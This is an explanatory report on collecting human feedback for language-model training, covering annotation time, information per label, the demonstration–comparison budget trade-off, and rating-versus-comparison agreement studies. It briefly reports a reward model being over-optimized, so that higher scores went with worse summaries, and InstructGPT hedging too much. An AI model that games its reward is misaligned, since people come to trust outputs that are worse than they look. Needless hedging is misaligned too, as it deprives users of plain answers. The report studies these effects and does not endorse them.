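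Timings from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover judging alone, so they don't show how much faster it is than writing. They do show that the time per judgement varies widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which aims to simulate how particular people judge answers, 21 evaluators each judged 100 items for helpfulness and another 100 for harmlessness. They took about 57 and 56 seconds per item respectively, excluding idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes to compare two long answers.

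*PERSONAJUDGE* also reports how long explanations took. Evaluators spent another 4.6 minutes per item going back over their helpfulness judgements and talking through their reasoning, and 5.1 minutes for harmlessness. A developer who wants annotators' reasons as well as their preferences should therefore expect annotation to take about six times as long, which is close to the time OpenAI's annotators needed to read a passage and write a summary.

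Two small studies from February 2026 timed comparisons against ratings and got different results. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, people took 10.7 seconds to choose between two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, eight participants rated captions in about 10 seconds each and were not significantly faster at comparing them. The amount of reading seems to explain the difference, because comparing meant reading twice as many captions, which took up most of the time participants saved by not having to settle on a number.

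Even for paintings, comparing saves less time if the data must be equally useful. Collecting five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take about 38 hours, and five comparisons for each would take 15. But the art study reports that ten comparisons per painting performed comparably to ratings, and collecting those would take 30 hours. Comparing then saves 21% of the time instead of 61%.

### How much one comparison tells a model

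A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison without ties can't carry more than one bit. A ranking of three summaries has six possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, even though it yields three comparisons. Some of InstructGPT's annotators ranked nine outputs. That yields 36 comparisons, which together carry at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit each.

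Sharing the reading still looks worthwhile when measured in bits per minute. One comparison in 4 minutes gives at most 0.25 bits a minute, while a ranking of three in 5.4 minutes gives at most 0.48. The gain is a little under twofold, less than the drop from 4 minutes per comparison to 1.8 would suggest.

Annotators' mistakes reduce the information further, and the agreement rate gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose each annotator has the same probability p of matching the consensus, meaning the answer most annotators would give, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree if both match the consensus or both miss it:

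agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

WebGPT's annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, which gives p ≈ 0.84. (The figure is approximate, because Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement.) If either answer was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the information left in a label is

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

or about 0.36 bits. Other agreement rates give the following:

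| Two annotators agree | One annotator matches the consensus | Information per label | Majority of three matches the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 bits | 81% |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 bits | 93% |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 bits | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 bits | 99% |

Information falls quickly as agreement drops, which is a reason not to hurry annotators. If WebGPT had halved the time per comparison to 5 minutes and agreement had fallen to 60%, each minute of work would have yielded 0.030 bits of information instead of 0.036. A developer has to measure whether agreement would fall that far.

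For training, it is usually better to spend extra labels on new pairs than to collect three votes on every pair. Under these assumptions, a majority vote of three at WebGPT's agreement rate carries about 0.64 bits, while three labels on three different pairs carry 1.09, and their random errors average out in the reward model. Voting makes more sense for a small test set, where each label has to be right.

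The 93% is also too high if annotators disagree mainly on close calls. Suppose half the pairs are toss-ups on which annotators agree 50% of the time, and they agree on 96% of the others. Average agreement is still 73%, but extra votes won't produce a meaningful winner for the toss-ups. Voting also doesn't correct errors that annotators share.

A demonstration seems to contain far more information than a comparison. Wu and colleagues estimate that a demonstration holds potentially thousands of bits, and a comparison less than one. GPT-3 chooses each token from about 50,000 options, so a token can carry up to 15.6 bits, and a 128-token summary up to about 2,000.

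Comparisons can be more useful than demonstrations even though they carry fewer bits. Most of the bits in a demonstration record incidental choices of wording, such as whether a character "ran" or "hurried" home, and the model could already write fluent sentences before it saw any demonstrations. The fraction of a bit in a comparison concerns a difference in quality between two outputs the model itself wrote. That probably explains how 10,000 comparisons could improve OpenAI's summaries more than 10,000 demonstrations did.

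### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many demonstrations and how many comparisons to buy. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this choice with over 1,000 training runs on open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They covered summarization, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school maths. They tested budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, with demonstrations making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each. The rest were comparisons, used mainly for direct preference optimization.

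Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best results came from making a larger share of them comparisons. The split made a large difference. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in maths, where the researchers call it a cold-start problem. The untuned model tended to answer maths questions without showing any working. It was hard for preference training to introduce step-by-step reasoning, because the model hardly ever produced it and was penalised for drifting from its starting point. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations was enough to teach the model the format, which comparisons could then refine, and improved results on a standard maths test by 15–20%.

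This fits OpenAI's results with book summaries, where comparisons helped most after 10,000 demonstrations. The thresholds are far apart, but the models and tasks also differ greatly, so there is no reason to expect a universal number. In maths, even the best split between demonstrations and comparisons brought only modest gains over demonstrations alone.

These results treat every example as equally expensive, but Raghavendra and colleagues also compared costs per label. When they generated maths data with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human work, they took published figures of $0.50–$1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, and described the ratio as between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1. Those prices give a ratio between 1.5 to 1 and 0.75 to 1, so at the low end a demonstration costs less than a comparison.

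Those human prices come from different projects and may not describe comparable work. At an hourly wage of $20, say, $0.50–$1.00 buys between one and a half and three minutes, less than OpenAI's annotators needed just to write a short summary. At the same wage and OpenAI's timings, labels would cost:

| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Book passage, one comparison per reading | $2.17 | $1.33 |
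| Book passage, three comparisons per reading | $2.17 | $0.60 |
| WebGPT | $5.00 | $3.33 |

The researchers simulated cost ratios from 10 to 1 down to 1 to 5. Buying demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations cost much less than comparisons. At most other ratios, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and then mostly comparisons. OpenAI's measured ratios, between 1.5 and 3.6, are well within the simulated range.

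In this study, however, the researchers did not time any annotators. They used existing datasets or generated the data with GPT-4o, which also judged the summaries and the helpfulness of answers. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The comparisons were also fixed in advance, whereas OpenAI's annotators compared outputs from the model being trained, which may make each comparison more useful.

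Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) followed up with models of up to 14 billion parameters in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*. They found that a developer with a budget of at least 5,000 examples does not need to get the split between demonstrations and comparisons very precise. On most tasks, splits covering 55–75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best result. When they made demonstrations two, five and ten times as expensive as comparisons, mainly in maths, the range of good splits generally widened.

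This can be consistent with the earlier finding that a good split is worth four times as much data. With several thousand examples, quality improves so slowly that a difference of a few percent can correspond to thousands of extra labels. Whether the split matters depends on what the developer cares about. A 10% tolerance is large if it means accepting 72% accuracy on a test where 80% was possible.

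Wang and colleagues left out the cost of experimenting with different splits, and they trained each model on data closely matched to its test. They estimated that computing cost at most $0.0003 per training example, less than a thousandth of the usual price of a human label. For models of this size, annotators' time is by far the larger expense, so a developer can afford to try several splits on a small model before paying people to write or rank more.

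## What model developers report about written and ranked data

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that many on the Meta team building Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, at first preferred written answers to rankings. Written answers give the model more to learn from per example, and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. The team ended up with 27,540 written answers and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 50 comparisons for every written answer.

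Developers' reports describe what a team noticed while building a model. They are good evidence that a method worked, but weaker evidence about why, because teams usually changed several things at once.

### Why Meta stopped paying people to write

Meta's team started with public collections of demonstrations and found that many lacked variety and quality. They got notably better results when they replaced millions of these examples with several thousand better ones from paid annotators. The quality of paid data also varied, and models trained on data from different annotation companies could perform very differently.

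The researchers then compared the annotators' answers with the fine-tuned model's on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive. A model can learn little from examples that are no better than its own answers, so Meta shifted its effort to having annotators compare answers. The researchers did this check themselves, informally, and don't say how often the model's answer was better.

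Touvron and colleagues attribute the result to how people write. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model that imitates them learns the whole range, including the poor answers. Such a model also can't do better than the best writers. Annotators are "arguably less subject to discrepancy" when they compare two outputs, so the reward model quickly learns to give poor answers low scores.

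The researchers cite no measurement for this last claim, and a fair one would be hard to define. Two annotators may write different but equally useful replies about the sore throat, so variation in writing is often harmless. But if they choose different winners from the same pair, they give the reward model contradictory data.

Meta's comparisons weren't uniformly consistent either. Annotators recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and the reward model for helpfulness predicted their choices far more accurately when the difference was large:

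| How much better the annotator found the chosen answer | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Annotators also agreed more often when the answers differed clearly. Meta therefore had good reason to trust comparisons to identify bad answers, but less to trust them when both answers were decent.

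### Summaries that beat the human originals

OpenAI had tested preference training against human writing three years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They didn't have to pay for demonstrations, because Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post. The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned models of several sizes to imitate the summaries.

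Paid annotators then made 64,832 comparisons. Over 40% of the pairs included the Reddit user's own summary, and models wrote all the other summaries. Before choosing, annotators wrote down what they thought each summary meant without having seen the post, because ambiguity is easier to miss after reading it.

After preference training on these comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that annotators preferred to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. Annotators preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from length, since preference training made the models' summaries longer. After an adjustment for length, annotators still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time.

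Annotators also scored summaries from 1 to 7, and the share that got full marks shows the limit on imitation well:

| Who wrote the summary | Share scoring 7 out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Reddit users | 23% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, imitation only | 20% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, with preference training | 45% |

The model trained to imitate Reddit users did about as well as they did, and preference training made it much better than them. But the Reddit users were not trained annotators following guidelines, so imitating them set a low limit on quality.

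Human text collected for another purpose can be surprisingly bad, and a model that imitates it learns its faults. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their models on news articles, where the standard reference summaries come from the highlights on news websites. Annotators preferred the article's first three sentences to these summaries. The researchers examined 20 cases where that preference was strong and found that 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article.

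### From summaries to general instructions

Ouyang and colleagues used the same approach to train InstructGPT, with a wider range of tasks and with demonstrations from paid annotators. Among versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred the one trained on both demonstrations and rankings 73% of the time over the one trained only on demonstrations, and 85% of the time over the original.

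Demonstrations accounted for part of the improvement. The imitation model, trained on about 13,000 relevant demonstrations, did better than GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. It also beat two versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on about a million less relevant examples each from public language datasets. Those versions won fewer than 30% of comparisons against it.

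These win rates compare models with one another, so they don't show whether InstructGPT wrote better than its annotators. WebGPT's best system narrowly beat its demonstrators, but it had 64 attempts at each question, while the demonstrators had one.

Ranking can also teach a model its annotators' tastes. OpenAI told annotators to reward outputs that acknowledge uncertainty, and the researchers suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately because too many factors were involved. An annotator writing a demonstration would probably have said that the pumpkin gets smashed.

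### How a model can outdo its writers

A model trained to imitate annotators reproduces the mix of answers they write. Suppose 70% of annotators warn against taking leftover antibiotics and 30% forget. The model will tend to include the warning about 70% of the time. If annotators then prefer answers with the warning, preference training can push that share towards 100%. This makes the model better than its average writer, although nobody has written anything better than before.

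To do better than the best writer among the annotators, a model has to produce an answer that none of them would have written, and someone has to recognise that it is better. A model can produce such an answer because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Touvron and colleagues compare judging answers to judging art, which many people can do without being accomplished artists.

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve. The table shows the calculated average gain from having a judge choose one of several answers, in standard deviations above the model's average answer. It compares a perfect judge with one whose scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality.

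| Number of answers | Perfect judge | Imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

A reward model trained on human comparisons is imperfect, but it still improves the result a lot when there are many answers to choose from. People could never read 100 answers to every prompt, but the model can score them all.

Meta did this directly, through rejection sampling. Its largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the team fine-tuned the largest model on the best answers. The team then repeated the process with the improved model, so answers that were unusually good in one round could become typical in the next.

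The procedure depends on the model producing some good answers to begin with. If each attempt has probability p of being good, the chance of at least one good answer in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 5% chance of giving a good answer on each attempt, 20 attempts will include at least one good answer 64% of the time, but if the chance is 0.1%, that falls to 2%. If the model never mentions the danger of leftover antibiotics, ranking its answers won't teach it to. A single demonstration would at least show it the missing warning. This cold-start problem is why comparisons alone worked so badly for maths in the budget experiments.

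The reward model must also remain reliable as the model it scores changes. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models to optimize an early reward model's score more and more strongly. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Meta reduced this risk by collecting new comparisons every week on outputs from its latest models.

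Selection can also make a model lose some of its skills. The third version of Llama 2-Chat that Meta trained this way had more trouble writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. Meta had been training each version only on answers from the one before it, and fixed the problem by including the best answers from all earlier versions.

### Did ranking make the difference?

All three projects added comparisons to models that had already learned from demonstrations, so the better models also had more data and more training. There were other differences too:

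| Project | Written answers | Ranked data | Another difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 123,169 summaries by Reddit users | 64,832 comparisons | Only the comparisons came from trained annotators |
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | The prompts came from different sources |
| Llama 2-Chat | 27,540 demonstrations | 1,418,091 comparisons | Annotators kept comparing new outputs as the model improved |

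Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have required annotators to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, which they couldn't afford. The best controlled case is still OpenAI's later study of book summaries, which found that comparisons worked better than more demonstrations once the model had learned from several thousand demonstrations.

InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings mostly used prompts from different sources, which is an underrated problem in interpreting its results. Annotators wrote about 89% of the prompts for demonstrations. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for rankings, all the prompts for reinforcement learning, and the prompts in the final test. Some of the 73% win rate may therefore reflect training on prompts like those in the test. On the other hand, Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to choose which version of the imitation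 model to keep, so their baseline had already benefited from the rankings.

The training method is a further complication, because reinforcement learning might help whatever the source of its reward. For the first several versions of Llama 2, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the model learns by imitating selected outputs, and the model kept improving. The improvement therefore didn't require reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The important step was probably choosing good outputs to learn from, which Meta did using comparisons.

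The Reddit experiment also suggests that ranking does more than remove occasional bad answers. In the final tests, every model wrote its summaries by taking the most probable token at each step, which should already avoid many unusual mistakes, yet the models with preference training still won easily.

### A thousand good examples

If the problem with demonstrations is uneven writing, a developer could also collect better ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves in a consistent style, and adapted the other 50 from an existing dataset.

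Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models:

| Compared with | LIMA's answer was better or about equal |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's DaVinci003 | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 43% |

DaVinci003 had been through preference training, so LIMA's result challenged the view that a good assistant needs such training. However, the figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and GPT-4 beat LIMA outright in 57% of cases.

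Zhou and colleagues propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge before fine-tuning, which mainly teaches it what style and format to use. If so, the annotators' writing limits a model less than Meta's researchers suggest. A good demonstration about sore throats can teach a way of answering that the model then applies to subjects the annotator knows nothing about.

They also found support for Meta's complaint about poor examples. They trained two smaller models on 2,000 answers each from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and filtered only one set for quality and style. An AI judge scored the answers of the model trained on the filtered set half a point higher on a scale from 1 to 6. Filtering is therefore another way to keep a model from learning bad writing.

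But LIMA doesn't isolate the effect of the format either, because the models it compares differed in their original training as well as their fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale, and that their model is less robust than commercial products. With only 13 safety examples in its training data, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and to 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

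LIMA also relied on people's judgements of which answers were best. Of its 1,000 examples, 550 came from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where the researchers chose from answers and stories that readers had voted to the top.

Touvron and colleagues saw LIMA as similar in spirit to their own finding that a limited set of clean demonstrations is enough, but went on to collect over a million comparisons. This fits the maths results in the budget experiments, where a few demonstrations set the format and comparisons then refined the answers.

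Later work tried to reduce other kinds of human effort. *ALMA* (2024) started with 5,000 prompts and used a language model to produce 100 million more. It sorted these into a million clusters and sampled across them, so that common kinds of prompt didn't crowd out rare ones.

### What people write and rank now

Lambert reports that strong models now write most demonstrations. The leading laboratories treat their human comparisons as a competitive asset, so open datasets and research projects are only a rough guide to what those laboratories do.

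AI judges supply most of the labels in some widely used open data. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies a rhetorical habit in scientific writing, examines four preference datasets that developers have used to train open models:

| Dataset | Pairs | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 | 270,000 | GPT-4o |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | People |
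| HelpSteer3 | 22,000 | People |

The four datasets contain about 11 AI-judged pairs for every pair judged by people, although four datasets are too few to establish a general ratio. LIMA had already given a reason to expect the shift to AI judges. On a shared set of 50 examples, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, while crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time. If an AI judge agrees with people nearly as often as they agree with each other, it is hard to justify paying people for every routine comparison.

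Developers still turn to people for specialised judgements. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority choice went into the training data. Stiennon and colleagues had found that majority voting raised annotators' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one judgement per pair to cover more pairs.

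Preference data can also contain human writing. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs in which experts rejected answers from several models. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the accepted answer. This is useful when none of the models' answers is good enough, because the expert can supply what is missing. However, the experts' writing ability again limits the model, since it is learning to write like them. A reward model trained on such pairs might also learn to recognise human style instead of quality.

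Editing is a compromise between writing and ranking. If an annotator deletes a bad sentence from an otherwise good reply, the corrected text can serve as a demonstration, and together with the original it makes a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues suggested using edits and written critiques because they doubted that comparisons were always the most efficient kind of feedback. In the Reddit project, annotators improved summaries with minimal edits. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time.

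For some tasks, developers do not need a person to write or judge each answer. A program can compare a maths answer with the known result or run tests on code, and the outcome can serve as the reward. Someone still has to supply the correct result or write the tests, and there is no equivalent check for a reply about a sore throat.

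## Whether relative judgements are more accurate than scores

People can score a model's answers instead of ranking them, and several experiments have compared the two methods. None asked people to write answers themselves, so the experiments can show whether ranking gives better data than scoring, but not whether it gives better data than written demonstrations.

### What "accurate" can mean

When there is no answer key, researchers usually measure accuracy by how often annotators agree with one another. They can also have the same person judge an item again later, compare annotators with experts, or use items with known answers, such as maths problems.

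An annotator can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone who always picks the longer reply will agree with herself every time, but a doctor might disagree with her choices. Known facts are the most reliable standard, but they cover only part of quality, since two replies can be equally correct and one far more useful.

Chance agreement is lower on a five-point scale than on a choice between two answers, so researchers usually turn scores into comparisons before comparing the two methods, treating the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then have to decide what to do with ties.

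Suppose two annotators score both answers in 100 pairs. On 60 pairs neither of them gives a tie, and they favour the same answer in 48 of these. Both give a tie on 10 pairs, and only one does on the other 30. Their agreement rate could be any of the following:

| Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Leave out every pair with a tie | 80% |
| Break ties by tossing a coin | 68% |
| Count a tie as a third possible answer | 58% |

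Researchers have used all three methods, so an agreement rate from one study can't be set directly against a rate from another.

### Search results, photographs and words

Search engine companies need people to judge how relevant web pages are to a query, so they faced the choice between scores and comparisons long before chatbots. In *Here or There* (2008), Carterette, Bennett and colleagues had six Microsoft employees judge pages for 51 real queries, about 12 pages per query. For some queries, an assessor rated pages one at a time on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect. For others, she saw two pages side by side and chose the more relevant one, sometimes with the option to say that one page was "definitely" better. In comparisons, assessors couldn't declare a tie, but they could mark a page as Bad, which removed it from later comparisons.

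Assessors agreed clearly more often when they compared pages than when they rated them. On average across the study's figures, two assessors comparing pages chose the same one (or both marked a page as Bad) about 74% of the time. When the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons and broke ties at random, the rate was about 64%. Corrected for chance, agreement was roughly 0.55 (kappa) for comparisons and 0.37 for ratings.

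The coin toss puts ratings at a disadvantage, because assessors who scored two pages equally might still have agreed on the better one if forced to choose. The researchers therefore recalculated the result for different levels of agreement on tied pages. Comparisons kept a significant advantage up to about 70% agreement, while ratings did significantly better above 80%. Agreement above 80% seems unlikely, since assessors agreed on only about 74% of all pairs, and pages with equal scores should be harder than average to tell apart.

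The median comparison took 2.87 seconds and the median rating 6.33. Part of this gap arose because the preferred page stayed on screen for the next comparison, so the assessor already knew it. When one of the pages was new, a comparison took 3.89 seconds, still less than a rating.

Ranking a whole set of pages takes many comparisons, however. At the median times, rating 15 pages takes about 95 seconds, while comparing all 105 possible pairs takes about five minutes. When assessors preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C over 99% of the time, so a sorting procedure can skip most pairs. Carterette and colleagues calculated that sorting 15 pages would need about 40 comparisons if the procedure also set aside the Bad ones, which would still take almost two minutes. Comparing gave more consistent data here, but a full ranking would not have been faster than rating every page.

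*Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) found that comparing images was more accurate and faster than rating them. The study used ten photographs, each with two kinds of processing, compression and sharpening, at three strengths. Compression makes a picture worse, while sharpening can improve it until it is overdone. Seventeen people took part in two rating experiments and 11 in two comparison experiments, and everyone repeated each experiment three times on different days.

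Raters scored either one image at a time or a processed image alongside the original. In the comparison experiments, people chose the better of two images, and in some they also marked on a continuous scale how much better it was. Choosing without marking the scale gave the least variable results and took the least time, provided there weren't too many versions of each photograph to compare. *Assessing image quality*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides that draws on this study, explains that comparing takes more judgements than scoring but less total time to reach the same sensitivity.

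Mantiuk and colleagues call the least variable method the most accurate, but low variance only means that repeating the experiment should give similar results. The viewing conditions also differed. Raters saw each image for three seconds and voted after it had disappeared, whereas people making a simple choice could look at both images for as long as they liked.

Annotators can also compare more than two items at once without ranking them all. In best–worst scaling, an annotator sees four items and picks the best and the worst. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) points out, this settles five of the six possible pairs, because only the order of the two middle items remains unknown. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) describes how to turn the choices into scores:

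score = share of times chosen best − share of times chosen worst

If "delighted" appears in eight sets of four words, and annotators choose it as the most positive word five times and the least positive once, its score is 5/8 − 1/8, or 0.5. The method turns simple choices into fine-grained scores between −1 and 1.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had several annotators judge how positive or negative each of 3,207 English words and phrases was, using both best–worst scaling and a rating scale. For the same total number of annotations, best–worst scaling was significantly more reliable, which means roughly that a fresh set of judgements would give more similar scores. The difference was largest with about five annotations per term or fewer, as in many annotation projects.

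For the same number of annotations, though, best–worst scaling requires more reading than rating does. Each best–worst judgement counts as one annotation but covers four terms, so with five annotations per term, each term appears in 20 judgements, compared with five when terms are rated individually. Reading three extra words takes almost no time, but reading three extra chatbot answers could take several minutes, so best–worst scaling is likely to save less work when the items are long.

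### Agreement on model outputs

The advantage of comparing is much less clear for chatbot answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and gave them 720 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had published. The annotators scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5. The same people also compared the answers in each pair, at a different time and with the items in a new order. They chose the better answer or said they had no preference, and marked how large the difference was. Two annotators judged each item.

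| | Scores turned into choices | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators made the same choice | 54% | 59% |
| Same choice, or at least one had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Direct choices did slightly better by the first measure and slightly worse by the second, because annotators who scored the answers produced fewer outright contradictions. On the original scales, weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for choices that included the size of the difference. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence in their data that comparing is easier or less ambiguous than scoring.

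The instructions may partly explain why comparing didn't help. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately let annotators interpret the word. Annotators with different ideas of what makes an answer good will disagree in either format. The Microsoft assessors, by contrast, all had the same guidelines on what counted as a relevant page.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* did find better agreement with relative judgements. Eight people judged how well captions described photographs. Each person rated ten captions from 1 to 5 and picked the better caption in each of twenty pairs, ten with captions for different photographs and ten with captions for the same photograph. The study turned the ratings into comparisons and left out ties.

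| | Agreement between participants | Kappa | Average difference in quality within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings turned into comparisons | 85% | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Comparing captions for different photographs | 95% | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| Comparing captions for the same photograph | 90% | 0.78 | 1.2 |

The last column uses the average scores that other people had given the captions. Its first figure was calculated from the study's data before ties were removed. The column shows that the 95% comes from much easier pairs, so the fairer comparison is between 90% and 85%. This still favours comparing, because people agreed more often even though the pairs were slightly closer in quality. But the captions differed between the tasks, and each task had only ten questions, so changing one answer changes a person's agreement with everyone else by ten percentage points.

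Comparing saved little time, and four of the eight participants were slower at comparing captions for the same photograph than at rating.

### When scores and choices contradict each other

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported that scores and choices disagreed for about 60% of comparisons. The two should agree if people express the same opinion in both formats. The study used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca, a small chat model. Thirteen crowd workers scored the answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Four workers judged each item in each format.

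| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Scores and choice favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Scores and choice favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. Direct contradictions made up only 14% of the total.

Workers also disagree with each other when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this for choices by comparing one worker with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same measure to the table above gives 63.1%, so changing from scores to choices caused about as much disagreement as changing from one worker to another. Random answers with the same share of ties would get about 55%, which suggests that these pairs were hard to judge in either format.

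Ratings did lose some detail. Workers scored around 80% of the answers above 4 out of 7, and scores tied on 41% of pairs, compared with 31% for direct choices. When most answers get similar high scores, the scores don't show which of two decent answers is better.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people score answers and choose between them, so they could compare each annotator's scores with her own choices. The two matched 60% of the time and contradicted each other 12% of the time, with ties making up the rest. When two different people made direct choices, they agreed 59% of the time and contradicted each other 19% of the time. An annotator was less likely to contradict herself than to contradict someone else, but seeing the answers together still changed many of her judgements.

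The researchers suggest that scoring and comparing may capture different aspects of quality. They found that the items people disagreed about most in one format were mostly not the same as in the other. With only two annotators per item, however, large disagreements depend partly on who judged which item, and this alone would make the two sets of items differ.

The format can also determine which training method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices. All of this feedback came from GPT-3.5, because collecting human feedback on that scale was too expensive. Each reward model then selected the best of 64 answers to each prompt, and people judged the selected answers against those of OpenAI's DaVinci003.

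When people chose between answers, Alpaca's answers won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% when the model trained on scores selected them, and 45.1% when the model trained on choices did. When people scored the answers separately, selection by the model trained on scores gave an improvement of about 5 points, and selection by the one trained on choices gave about 4. Training on comparisons had a clear advantage only when people also evaluated the results by comparison. A developer who uses the same format to collect training data and test models may therefore overestimate how good that format is.

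### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two replies doesn't show how much better one is, and it can hide that both are bad. If one reply tells the user to take leftover antibiotics and the other tells him to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, the annotator still has to rank one first.

A reward model trained only on such choices has the same gap, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA project that collected both scores and comparisons, a reward model trained on helpfulness scores returned numbers mostly between 0 and 4, where 0 meant unhelpful and 4 perfectly helpful. The best model trained with comparisons returned numbers from −33.5 to 2.7, which had meaning only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

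A reward model trained only on comparisons can pick the best of ten answers to a prompt, but it can't determine whether that answer is good enough. This may not matter much for reinforcement learning, since the language model only has to learn which of its answers are better. But it matters to a developer building a set of good demonstrations, who needs to reject every answer below a certain standard.

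The image-caption study gives a rough idea of how much information is lost when ratings are reduced to comparisons. The researchers trained one model on average ratings and another on the same number of comparisons derived from those ratings. The second model was only about 1% worse at ordering captions, but about 4% worse at predicting scores on a linear scale. Because the comparisons came from the ratings, the experiment shows the effect of discarding the size of the differences between ratings, but doesn't test whether people compare more accurately than they rate.

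Scores lose information too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness score. Two answers can both deserve a 3 out of 4 and still differ in ways that matter to people.

### Graded preferences and added scores

Developers can recover some of the missing information by asking how much better the preferred answer is. NVIDIA's annotators saw a prompt with two answers, scored each on several five-point scales, and then graded their preference as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely for differences. But they could mark both answers as invalid, much as the Microsoft assessors could mark a web page as Bad.

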